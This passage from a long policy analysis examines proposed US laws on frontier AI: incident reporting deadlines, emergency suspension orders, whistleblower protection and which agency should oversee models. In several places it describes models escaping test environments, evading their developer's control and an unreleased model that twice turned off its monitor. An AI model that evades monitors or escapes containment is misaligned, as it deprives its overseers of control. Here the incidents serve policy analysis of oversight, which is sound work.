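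The report must give the date, explain why the event is a critical safety incident and indicate whether it is associated with internal use. The bill also calls for "information relating to such incident" but does not specify what that includes. The developer could arguably comply in three sentences, without identifying the model, explaining how it escaped or disclosing whether the tests are continuing. The Under Secretary can require more by regulation, but has no deadline for doing so.

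The bill also does not require the developer to warn the owner of a system that its model has entered. If the model had copied files from a hospital, the hospital would need that warning more urgently than the Commerce Department would. Only the developer has a duty to report, so an outside company testing the model could notice an escape first and legally stay silent.

### How fast, and about what

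The June draft reportedly gave developers 15 days to report an incident. That is enough time to find out what happened, but other companies may need to defend themselves sooner. A 72-hour report will often be incomplete, as OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face incident was. Congress could require developers to submit a brief notice within 72 hours and a full account after 30 days, and to preserve their logs from the start.

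Representative Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would create a reporting duty without the rest of a national framework. Developers would have to report dangerous capabilities as well as security breaches and safety incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. They would have seven days to report, and the Commerce Department would have 48 hours to alert Congress to the most serious cases, according to Collab365's *US lawmaker proposes mandatory reporting for serious AI safety failures*. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reports that Moran believes a separate bill could have a better chance of bipartisan support.

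| Proposal | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| June discussion draft | Unauthorized access to weights, failed safeguards, loss of control | Reportedly 15 days |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches, safety incidents | Reportedly 7 days |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The four events | 72 hours, or 24 hours to law enforcement if lives are at risk |
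| Trahan's November revisions | Also near misses, incidents affecting critical infrastructure, and incidents the developer should have known about | Depends on the bill text |

Requiring developers to report capabilities would alert the government before anything went wrong. If a developer's engineers found that a model could take over hospital networks, Commerce would learn of it while the model was still in testing. But it is hard to decide when a capability has been found, since evidence usually builds up over many tests.

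Trahan's November additions would also fill some gaps in the July text. One gap is near misses, which could include a model that tries to leave its test environment but is blocked by a firewall. Another is attacks on critical infrastructure. If criminals used a frontier model to shut down a water utility for a day, and the attack fell short of a catastrophe, the July text would probably not require a report because the model would have done what its users wanted.

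### No one to investigate

The Under Secretary must review the developer's report of Monday's escape, but the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to subpoena the logs, question the engineers or inspect the test environment.

If the developer is very large, the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment from a licensed evaluator and demand the supporting material, but the evaluator may have approved the safeguards that failed. With a smaller developer, the Under Secretary can only ask for more information. The Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking the law and obtain documents in the lawsuit, but a developer that reports an escape on time may not have broken any law.

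In aviation, one body collects confidential reports and another investigates accidents. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report mistakes and near misses to a system run by NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

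The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, and Congress gave it the power to subpoena records and witnesses. It can't fine anyone, and people suing for damages can't use its conclusions as evidence, so engineers and airlines have less to fear from explaining what went wrong.

The NTSB's investigation of the January 2025 midair collision near Reagan National Airport, which killed 67 people, shows what such a board can achieve. It issued urgent recommendations on helicopter routes within six weeks. Its final report followed on February 17, 2026, with 50 recommendations, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Aviation Safety Bill to Address Factors in DCA Crash Released* (2026). In April the House passed a bill that addresses all 50, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee.

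However, the board cannot make anyone follow its recommendations. Shepardson (2026) reported in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* that the board's chair was still urging Congress in late July to end a months-long standoff over competing safety measures. An AI board would also have to work faster, because a developer may replace a model several times in the nearly 13 months the final crash report took. Congress could require preliminary findings within 60 days and a written response from the developer soon afterwards.

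Confidential reporting also depends on companies taking part. Railroads have a similar system for reporting near misses, and a House bill from February 2026 would require Amtrak and all the largest freight railroads to join it, according to *House members introduce rail safety bill* (2026). An AI version should be open to staff at every frontier developer, even if their employer does not want to take part.

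The federal government has already tried a board for investigating computer security incidents. In 2021, President Biden used an executive order to create the Cyber Safety Review Board, a Department of Homeland Security panel made up of officials and private experts. The board concluded in a 2024 report that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese break-in to its email service and needed to overhaul its security culture.

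The board had no subpoena power, so it depended on companies to cooperate. It also had not been established by statute, and in January 2025 the department dismissed its members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. The review stopped before the board published any findings. An AI board created by executive order could end the same way, probably during an investigation that embarrassed the administration or a company it favored.

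### Employees who see the problem first

Suppose the engineer who reads Thursday's logs tells a manager, who decides not to report the escape. The engineer can send Commerce a confidential report as a member of the public. But if the company works out who sent it and fires the engineer, the FRONTIER Act provides no remedy. The June draft included protection against retaliation. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) described that protection as raising leading state laws to a national standard.

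Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but many of the dangers AI researchers worry about are not yet illegal, as *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made the same complaint in an open letter in June 2024. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had given him little protection.

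State law is an imperfect model. Late amendments to California's law narrowed which employees qualify for whistleblower protection, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law's main protections cover staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who happens to see the incident logs might not qualify.

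A federal provision should cover all employees and contractors who reasonably believe that a model poses a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. It should also make confidentiality agreements unenforceable against reports to the government.

Retaliation is hard to prove because an employer can usually give another reason for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the firing, and an outsider cannot tell who is right. Federal law makes such cases easier for airline workers, who have to show only that their report contributed to the firing. The airline must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Congress could apply the same rule to AI developers.

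### Too many reports, trade secrets and self-incrimination

A broad reporting duty could overwhelm a small office. Anthropic's automated search for incidents, for example, flagged millions of records but found no new case as serious as those the company already knew about. A company facing fines of $1 million a day will be tempted to report anything doubtful. The July definition is too broad in one respect, because an employee who opens a file of model weights with an expired permission has arguably gained unauthorized access.

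Defining incidents better would help more than weakening the duty to report them. Congress could exclude harmless mistakes by authorized staff and reserve the 72-hour deadline for cases where a model or an intruder got past the last safeguard. Developers could report near misses monthly in a standard format. NASA's aviation reporting system handles roughly 100,000 reports a year, so even a large number of AI reports is manageable if Congress pays for people to read them.

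Companies also worry about trade secrets. ArcaMax reported that Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, warned that the June draft's data-sharing requirements "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records". The FRONTIER Act limits access to incident reports to officials who need the information, but its exemption from the Freedom of Information Act covers only the evaluators' reports and related material. To keep an incident report private, a developer would have to rely on the general exemption for confidential business information, which requesters could challenge. State public-records laws may also apply to incident reports that state attorneys general choose to receive. Congress could extend the federal exemption to incident reports and require states to keep them confidential.

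Too much secrecy would keep developers from learning from each other's incidents. Starting in 2028, the Under Secretary must send Congress and the President a yearly summary of incidents, without company names or details that would compromise trade secrets or "risk-prevention mechanisms". Readers might learn that several models had escaped but not how. A quick warning about the first of the 2026 escapes could have helped other developers check their own tests. The Under Secretary should be able to send all developers a technical description of a failure within days, without naming the company.

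The objection about self-incrimination is more serious. The constitutional right to remain silent protects individuals but not corporations, so Congress can require a developer to report its own failures. But the report might show that the developer violated its safety framework, an offense that carries a fine, and victims could use the report in a lawsuit, so lawyers would advise the company to disclose as little as the law allows.

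The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 already deals with this problem for cyberattacks. It provides for hospitals, utilities and similar companies to report serious attacks within 72 hours. Litigants cannot use the reports as evidence, and regulators cannot base a penalty solely on them. If a company fails to report, the cybersecurity agency CISA can subpoena the information and pass it to prosecutors or regulators.

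The same arrangement would suit frontier developers. If a company reported Monday's escape promptly and truthfully, nobody could use the report against it, although its logs and emails would remain available as evidence. It would get no protection if it hid the escape, and the investigator could subpoena everything.

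## Stopping or restricting a dangerous model

A developer may report an incident while the model involved is still running. The government then needs a way to restrict the model, and Congress has to decide how much officials must prove before restricting it. Proposals range from an order to fix one fault to a ban on whole kinds of AI.

### Six powers, from weakest to strongest

A corrective order tells a developer to fix a specific problem, such as a broken monitor, without taking the model out of use. The revisions to the FRONTIER Act that Trahan summarized in November would give the government this power. A mistaken corrective order does little harm to a developer, so Congress could reasonably let an official issue one on modest evidence.

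Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in October. Critics called the draft autocratic and objected to technology companies deciding how many deaths are acceptable, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). That objection applies equally to the FRONTIER Act, which sets its own threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The more important difference is that Anthropic's draft would leave a model in use until a judge agreed to block it. Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, but the government would have to explain a technical danger in that time, using evidence mostly held by the company.

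An emergency order lets an official act before the developer contests the order. The FRONTIER Act gives this power to the Secretary of Commerce. The SAFE AI Act would include "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Representatives Lieu and Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action after consulting the Commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

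Orders under the Kill Switch Act depend on events that have already happened, not on predictions. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) lists the triggers as loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. An official can prove an event more easily than a risk, but an order triggered by deaths comes too late to prevent them.

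The Senate negotiators discussed letting the government block the release of models it judges unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court, and the senators had not settled how far this power would go, according to Stan. Depending on the wording, the company might have to convince a judge that the officials were wrong.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing program before they deploy an advanced model, but it would not require a particular score. The program would also develop options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalization, and the department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system to Congress, according to the text on congress.wiki.

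According to Reason, the Sanders–Casar proposal would ban superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The government would have to prove that a system has a forbidden trait, but not that it is about to hurt anyone. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. That ban would also need a careful definition, because developers already use models to write code and run experiments.

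| Power | Proposal | Who must prove what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective order | Trahan's November revisions | Government: a specific fault | After finding the fault |
| Block with a court's agreement | Anthropic's draft | Government: imminent catastrophic risk | Before the block starts |
| Emergency order | FRONTIER Act; SAFE AI outline | Official: imminent catastrophic risk, or serious and immediate danger | Under the FRONTIER Act, mostly after the order starts |
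| Block on release, open to challenge | Senate talks | Government: that the model is unsafe; the company may contest this in court | Before release |
| Compulsory testing | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Developer: that it has taken part | Before deployment |
| Prohibition | Sanders–Casar bill | Government: that a system has a forbidden trait | From development onward |

### When the tester runs out of time

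Requiring approval before a model's release was once a mainstream idea. In 2023, according to CSIS, OpenAI supported licensing powerful models. The politics have since changed. In his June order, President Trump disclaimed any mandatory license, though Congress could still create one. Cantwell's October framework, which includes an audit before release, comes closest to requiring approval.

An approval law needs a rule for what happens when the government has not finished its review. A company seeking FDA approval for a new drug has to wait. By contrast, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, but can then go ahead unless officials ask for more information or a court stops them.

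OpenAI's blueprint resembles merger law but gives the government even less power. CAISI would have to run a test but could not use it to block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with releases.

That capacity need not be enormous. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If each submitted one new or substantially changed model a month, CAISI would have 60 to test each year. If a test took one team six weeks and a team worked 48 weeks a year, each team could test eight models. CAISI would then need eight teams, or about 80 people if each team had ten. With only three teams, it could test 24 models, and the deadline would pass for the other 36 before they were tested. If developers had to wait for a test instead, the shortage would delay those 36 models, most of them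 probably harmless.

### The emergency order, day by day

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, has the most detailed procedure of these proposals. The Secretary may issue an order suspending or restricting a frontier developer's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. The order can cover everything the developer does with the model, or only a particular use, group of users or means of access. It can also be limited to the period when a specified safeguard is missing.

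The process may begin with a referral from a licensed evaluator, which must make it within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The Secretary has no deadline for responding and does not have to act.

The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If the danger is too urgent to wait, the Secretary can skip this step by giving written reasons, but must offer the chance promptly afterwards. The calendar below assumes the developer asks for a hearing on the last possible day and loses.

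| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
| 3 | Deadline for sending the order to four congressional committees |
| 10 | The developer asks for an expedited hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary's decision |
| 42 | The Secretary issues a final order |
| 45 | The provisional order would have lapsed without a final order |
| 132 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |
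| 222 | A 90-day renewal lapses unless the Secretary renews it again |

A final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis. Each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time, but the bill does not limit the number of renewals.

A developer may get its model back sooner by requesting a hearing early, because the provisional order also lapses seven days after the hearing decision. If the developer applies on day 1 and the decision comes on day 31, the order lapses on day 38. A developer that never applies gives up its hearing, and the Secretary can issue a final order once the ten days have passed.

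The deadlines also put pressure on the Secretary. If the Secretary does not decide by day 45, the provisional order lapses, and the Secretary cannot issue a final order or repeat the provisional one unless the facts have materially changed. A developer could exploit this by submitting thousands of pages of technical evidence. Congress could allow one short extension, with a judge's approval, if the developer caused the delay.

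At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and give the developer the information behind it. The bill does not define the phrase, but federal contracting rules use it as the standard for suspending a contractor, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. If courts borrowed that meaning, the Secretary could win without showing that a catastrophe was more likely than not. That standard is sensible for a temporary order, since even a 5 percent chance of a pandemic would justify a pause.

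### Court review and penalties

No court can review a provisional order until a final order replaces it, except on a claim that the law itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, violates the Constitution. In the example above, the developer could sue on day 42 at the earliest. The federal district court in Washington, DC, would have ten days to set a schedule but no deadline for a ruling, and the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, the developer might never get a ruling on whether the order was justified.

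The court may set aside a final order only if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful. The court checks whether the Secretary considered the important evidence and explained the decision rationally, but does not decide independently whether the model is dangerous. If three of five tests indicated danger, the court would probably uphold an order that discussed all five, but might set aside one that omitted the two favorable results.

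Violating an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, which might not be enough to make a very large company comply. But a person who willfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, faces up to ten years in prison, a risk executives are unlikely to accept. The Attorney General can also get an injunction without the usual proof of irreparable harm. The Kill Switch Act relies on larger fines of up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*.

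Penalties do not help if the developer cannot stop the model. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that an order has little value if nobody can carry it out or if nobody knows which other systems depend on the model. The Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. The FRONTIER Act's list of what a safety framework must contain does not include this ability. Congress could add it, along with a yearly drill.

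### The only route, even for the President

The FRONTIER Act makes these orders the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, may limit a frontier developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If an official imposes such a limit any other way, it is unenforceable and the developer can sue to stop it.

The clause responds to a problem seen in June, when Commerce restricted Anthropic's models without a hearing or a deadline. If the FRONTIER Act had been in force and Commerce's reason had been imminent catastrophic risk, Anthropic could have asked a court to block the restrictions.

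Commerce could still have given a different reason, such as keeping the models from foreign intelligence services. The clause covers actions taken "in whole or in substantial part" because of catastrophic risk, so Anthropic could have argued that the stated reason was a pretext. But it would have needed evidence of officials' real reasons. The clause leaves other powers available against smaller dangers. For example, the FTC could ask a court to stop a company from deceiving its customers, but not to stop a test because it might cause a catastrophe.

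A president might claim a constitutional power to act anyway. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress. Under the clause, a president who bypassed the emergency-order procedure would be in that position.

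It could also interfere with other parts of a national framework. Under the bill, no other law authorizes a restriction on this ground unless it "expressly refers to this section". Congress would need to include such a reference in Trahan's corrective orders and in the Kill Switch Act, or developers would argue that the clause blocks both.

### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose a developer's engineers write code every day with an unreleased model that no customer has used. Its logs show that it has twice turned off a monitor.

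A corrective order would suit this case well. The government could require the developer to put the monitor beyond the model's reach while letting the engineers keep working. Representative Subramanyam's proposed language on containing models, which Kelley describes, could give such an order a clear standard to enforce.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency order could also stop the model, because it expressly covers internal use. The Secretary could allow an exception for the engineers who need to run the model to find out what went wrong. A court could issue a similar order under Anthropic's draft if the draft's wording covers internal use, though a judge might not accept two disabled monitors as evidence that a catastrophe was imminent.

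A power over releases would not cover this model, because the developer is not releasing it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bar on deployment has the same weakness. The September coalition letter published by ARI calls for examining models before internal as well as external deployment, which would fill the gap. The Kill Switch Act may not apply either. Tom's Hardware describes the bill's orders as covering deployed models, although an escape by unreleased models prompted it.

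The government can use these powers only if someone tells it about the logs. A very large developer's licensed evaluator might find them, but a laboratory with no revenue would not have one. The problem is worse for the Sanders–Casar ban, because a company that secretly built a forbidden system would have every reason not to report it.

### Weights already downloaded worldwide

Suppose a developer publishes a frontier model's weights in March. By June, people in 90 countries have downloaded 300,000 copies. Researchers then discover that, after a few hundred dollars of further training, the model can give competent instructions for making a dangerous virus.

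The Secretary could order the developer to take down its own copy and stop releasing updates, but the other 300,000 copies would remain. A carmaker can recall a car because it has records of who bought it and the owner wants the repair. Nobody has a list of the people who downloaded the weights, and anyone planning to make the virus would ignore a recall.

The FRONTIER Act is less strict than its broad coverage of models suggests. An order applies to any model made by modifying the original weights, and to any model developed after the order that is trained substantially on the original's outputs. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know about the order and act together with them. Someone outside these groups who modifies a downloaded copy is not bound, even though the order applies to the modified model. The Secretary could issue a separate order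 against that person only if they count as a frontier developer, which depends on the bill's unclear rule about who is responsible for the original training run.

The rule on derived models also has a gap. If a developer trains a small model on the dangerous model's answers a week before the order, the order does not automatically cover the small model. The small model is probably also below the compute threshold, so the Secretary could not restrict it separately.

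Congress could reduce the problem by letting an emergency order also bind American companies that host the model, once they are notified. Copies hosted abroad or held privately would remain available.

A 1979 case shows the limits of stopping publication. A federal judge blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case that September after a newspaper published similar information. The case also raised the question of whether the First Amendment allows the government to block publication at all, and publishers of model weights would argue that it does not.

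Review before release therefore matters most for open-weight models. Congress could require a developer to offer a frontier model through its own servers for 60 days before publishing the weights. If testers found a serious danger in that time, the developer could still fix the model or withdraw it. The delay would frustrate researchers who need the weights, and testers would not find every danger in 60 days, but a developer cannot recall weights after publishing them.

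| Power | Model used only inside the company | Weights already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective order | Works if the government learns of the fault | Can fix only the developer's own copy |
| Block with a court's agreement | Possible if the law covers internal use | Too late for existing copies |
| FRONTIER Act emergency order | Works if the government learns of the danger | Binds the developer and those acting with it |
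| Block on release | No effect | Too late; effective only beforehand |
| Compulsory testing before deployment | No effect before deployment | Could reveal the danger beforehand |
| Prohibition | Applies, but hard to detect | Could deter publication but not recover copies |

### Waiting for "imminent" danger

The word "imminent" suggests a harm that is about to happen. A model could help someone design a virus in January that causes an outbreak in September. By the time the outbreak is imminent, suspending the model achieves very little.

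The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This is broader than the ordinary meaning of "imminent", because the harm itself may not have to be close. On a literal reading, a model that could help make a virus next year already poses a present risk, so the Secretary could act on almost any serious catastrophic risk.

A developer would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" redundant, and courts try to avoid interpreting a law that way. The answer would also determine how much the exclusivity clause covers, since the clause uses the same term. Congress should state whether the harm must be near in time.

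In the July break-ins, OpenAI's models evaded their developer's control, which is one of the kinds of conduct the bill lists. But to issue an order, the Secretary would also have had to find a material risk of harm above the bill's catastrophic threshold, and on a narrow reading the break-ins would probably not have justified one. A loss-of-control trigger like the Kill Switch Act's would fit the break-ins better if it also covered unreleased models.

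ARI criticizes the FRONTIER Act for letting developers decide whether to release dangerous models. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) goes further and argues that waiting for an incident is too late. It proposes placing federal examiners inside the leading companies, as bank supervisors do at banks, to review safeguards while a model is being built. It also proposes that several agencies publish a scale of hazard levels within six months, modeled on those for nuclear facilities and disease laboratories, with required safeguards at each level.

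Such a scale would also make emergency decisions easier. Bureau of AI observes that phrases like "serious and immediate danger" require judgment, which an official would have to exercise under pressure. If a published standard already barred level 4 models from internet access, the official would only have to check the model's level and whether it was connected. But the standard might not cover the next kind of danger, so the Secretary would still need some discretion.

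### Errors in both directions

An official can stop a safe model or fail to stop a dangerous one. Suppose a 45-day suspension would cost the developer and its customers $2 billion, and would completely prevent a possible $100 billion catastrophe. The suspension is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe exceeds

$2 billion ÷ $100 billion = 2 percent.

Even if the damage is certain, the same suspension costs more than it saves when that damage would be only slightly above the bill's $1 billion threshold.

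The result changes if the Secretary could remove the danger with a narrower order that blocks unverified users from the model's hacking functions. At a cost of $50 million, that order would be worthwhile if the chance of the larger catastrophe exceeded 0.05 percent or the chance of the smaller one exceeded 5 percent. These figures include only financial losses, and a risk of 50 deaths would justify more caution than the property damage alone.

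The bill does not require the Secretary to compare costs or choose the narrowest order. However, the Secretary must lift any part of an order that is not needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk, and has 14 days to answer a developer who requests this. Congress could apply the same test when the Secretary issues the order. Hospitals that use the model to summarize records would then not lose it for two weeks because its hacking functions are dangerous.

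A narrow order can also have wide effects. Anthropic responded to June's limit on foreign access by cutting off all users. Regulators could more easily avoid such effects if developers had ways to separate users and functions in advance of an order.

### Political misuse

An official who can suspend a company's main product can also threaten to do so. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk shows that this is a real concern. An administration could suspend a critic's new model for 45 days while a friendlier rival took the critic's customers.

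The FRONTIER Act has some protections against this. The Secretary must give reasons to Congress within three days and cannot keep reissuing the same provisional order. But the Secretary's own department runs the hearing, the public may not see a provisional order, and the courts can't review the reasons for it until there is a final order. The bill's exception for constitutional claims clearly covers a challenge to the law itself, but it may not cover a company's claim that the Secretary used a valid law to punish it for its opinions.

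The bill requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the Secretary has published methods for conducting one. This gives the Secretary an incentive not to publish any, because a final order is easier to issue without an assessment. A deadline for publishing the methods would remove that incentive.

Aviation law offers a better model for early review. The FAA can suspend an airline's certificate immediately in an emergency. The airline then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board to review whether an emergency exists, and the board must rule within five days. Congress could let the Washington court review a provisional AI order on a similar schedule while the order stayed in force. The judge would decide only whether the Secretary had a reasonable basis for acting before a full hearing.

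Anthropic's draft protects companies even better, because an official could not act without a judge's approval. But waiting for that approval would delay action in the rare case where hours matter. It seems better to let the Secretary act alone for a week and require a court's agreement to continue.

### Delay and rivals abroad

Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that House Speaker Johnson has said Congress should "not smother American innovation", and that President Trump has said China's president does not intend to stand in AI's way. On this view, each week that officials delay an American model gives Chinese developers more time to catch up.

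The strength of this argument depends on what the government delays. Delaying a model's release costs the developer sales, but its engineers can keep using the model to build the next one, so the country's technical lead changes little. An order against internal use or training slows that work directly. The long pause in advanced development that Sanders and Casar propose would shrink that lead unless other countries agreed to pause too.

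For open weights, the same argument favors a 60-day wait. Publishing an American model's weights gives foreign developers its capabilities for free, so the wait would slow them as well. Hawley and Blumenthal, who wrote to congressional leaders in September that industry-led evaluations were "not enough", could make that case to colleagues who worry more about China than about rogue models.

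## Choosing the responsible agency

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would decide whether to suspend a dangerous model. The Secretary also runs the program President Trump ordered in July 2025 to promote exports of American AI, so a suspension could halt sales of a product the department is helping to sell. Congress could give the power to another agency, but no existing one has everything the job requires.

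### What the job requires

An agency in charge of frontier models would need:

- the legal power to demand records, write binding rules and stop a model;
- technical staff who can test a frontier model and recognize a poor evaluation;
- access to classified information, because the government keeps secret much of what a tester must know about weapons;
- independence from developers and from the White House, so that neither can alter a technical finding;
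- money that does not disappear after one bad budget year;
- no duty to promote the AI industry.

Congress can grant an agency legal powers and money in a single law, but experienced staff and a reputation for independence take years to build. A comparison of today's agencies should therefore give more weight to staff and reputation.

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for federal oversight of the most extreme AI risks. It listed four possible overseers: the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a committee of existing agencies modeled on the one that reviews foreign purchases of American companies. A follow-up bill that December, S. 5616, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power. The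 bill lapsed within weeks, when that Congress ended, and the proposals of 2026 have reopened the choice.

### Commerce and its testing center

CAISI, which tests models under voluntary agreements, is the government's most experienced civilian team for this work. It has also evaluated foreign models such as DeepSeek V4, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 survey by Horizon, an organization that places technical experts in federal offices.

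The center is very small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. To test one model a month from each of five developers, the center would need about 80 people. At $300,000 per person for pay, benefits and overhead, they would cost $24 million a year, before any spending on computing.

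The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration chose a former Anthropic researcher for the job but reversed the decision within days. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) notes that Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration over military use of its models. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned without public explanation in July, after three months in the job, as Collins reported in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (2026). The head of NIST, the center's parent institute, is now also the center's acting director.

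The center has stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August Congress began asking why. ABC News reported that, according to two former officials, the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people see an advantage in this because a center closer to the President might get more attention and money. But outsiders would have more reason to doubt its findings about companies the President likes or dislikes, especially if they could not read the reports.

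Commerce has a conflicting duty at several levels. Besides the department's export program, NIST's stated mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness. The administration recently renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which puts innovation ahead of standards. (Most bills and commentators still use the old name.)

The Commerce Department already regulates exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes rules, investigates violations and punishes violators. The bureau had a budget of about $190 million in fiscal year 2025. But its expertise is in what companies may sell abroad, and it would need new staff to judge whether a model is safe to use in the United States.

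White House policy on the department's role has also changed quickly. In early May, economic adviser Kevin Hassett described a system in which companies would have to prove models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug" (Fortune, 2026). Less than four weeks later, the President signed the June order, which disclaimed any mandatory license. A developer planning a model that takes a year to build needs rules that last more than a year, and only a statute can provide them.

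### The offices that bills would create in Commerce

The FRONTIER Act would give most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote, which the department's other under secretaries require. The bill also sets no term of office, so the Secretary could dismiss the official after an unwelcome finding.

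The bill authorizes no money for the office. It lets the Under Secretary charge large developers fees, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them, so the fees could not pay the staff who write the rules, license evaluators, and read incident reports. The bill also does not mention CAISI, so the new office would have no right to use its testers.

The more generous June discussion draft would have written CAISI into law, given it the job of licensing evaluators, and authorized $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. On the estimate above, 80 testers would cost about a quarter of that, leaving $76 million a year for computing, licensing and inspections. But the appropriations committees would still have decided each year how much to provide. The Secretary would also have appointed the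 director, so the draft did more for the center's capacity than for its independence.

Trahan's November revisions would put a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary in charge. Confirmation lets senators question a nominee in public about ties to developers and ask for commitments, such as publishing test results. It would not stop the President from firing the official later, and requiring it can leave a post empty for a long time. CISA had no Senate-confirmed director in June and was on its third acting director, according to Horizon. Congress could reduce this risk by specifying in the statute that a career deputy takes over during a vacancy.

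The House Science Committee approved a different plan, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, on June 25 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST. The center would test American models by agreement and could study foreign ones, but it would have no power to write or enforce rules.

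H.R. 9363 authorizes $20 million a year, twice CAISI's current allocation but less than 80 testers would cost. The Secretary could hire up to 15 specialists at salaries up to the Vice President's, roughly $290,000. That would help with recruitment, although leading developers can offer much more. The bill lets the director publish evaluations but does not require it, so they could continue to go unpublished. The center would close after five years unless Congress renewed it.

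One of the center's three listed activities is to support continued American leadership in AI. Congress could leave that job to the rest of the department by deleting one line from the bill. The bill allows the Secretary to study whether the center should become a separate agency within Commerce and what further powers it needs, which suggests that the center is meant as a first step.

| Proposed office | Who chooses its head | Money | Main powers |
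|---|---|---|---|
| Under Secretary for AI Security (FRONTIER Act) | Commerce Secretary | None authorized; fees for registration only | Writes rules, licenses evaluators, receives incident reports |
| CAISI (June draft) | Commerce Secretary | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | Develops standards, licenses evaluators |
| Assistant secretary (Trahan's November revisions) | President, with Senate confirmation | Depends on the bill text | Depends on the bill text |
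| Center for AI Security and Innovation (H.R. 9363) | Commerce Secretary, through the head of NIST | $20 million a year authorized, 2027–2032 | Tests by agreement; no regulation |

### Energy and its laboratories

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make the Energy Department responsible for compulsory testing. The department spends roughly $50 billion a year and employs around 100,000 people, including contractors. Its 17 national laboratories include some of the most powerful supercomputers in the world. Three of them (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) design and maintain nuclear weapons and have secure facilities where cleared staff can test models against classified knowledge.

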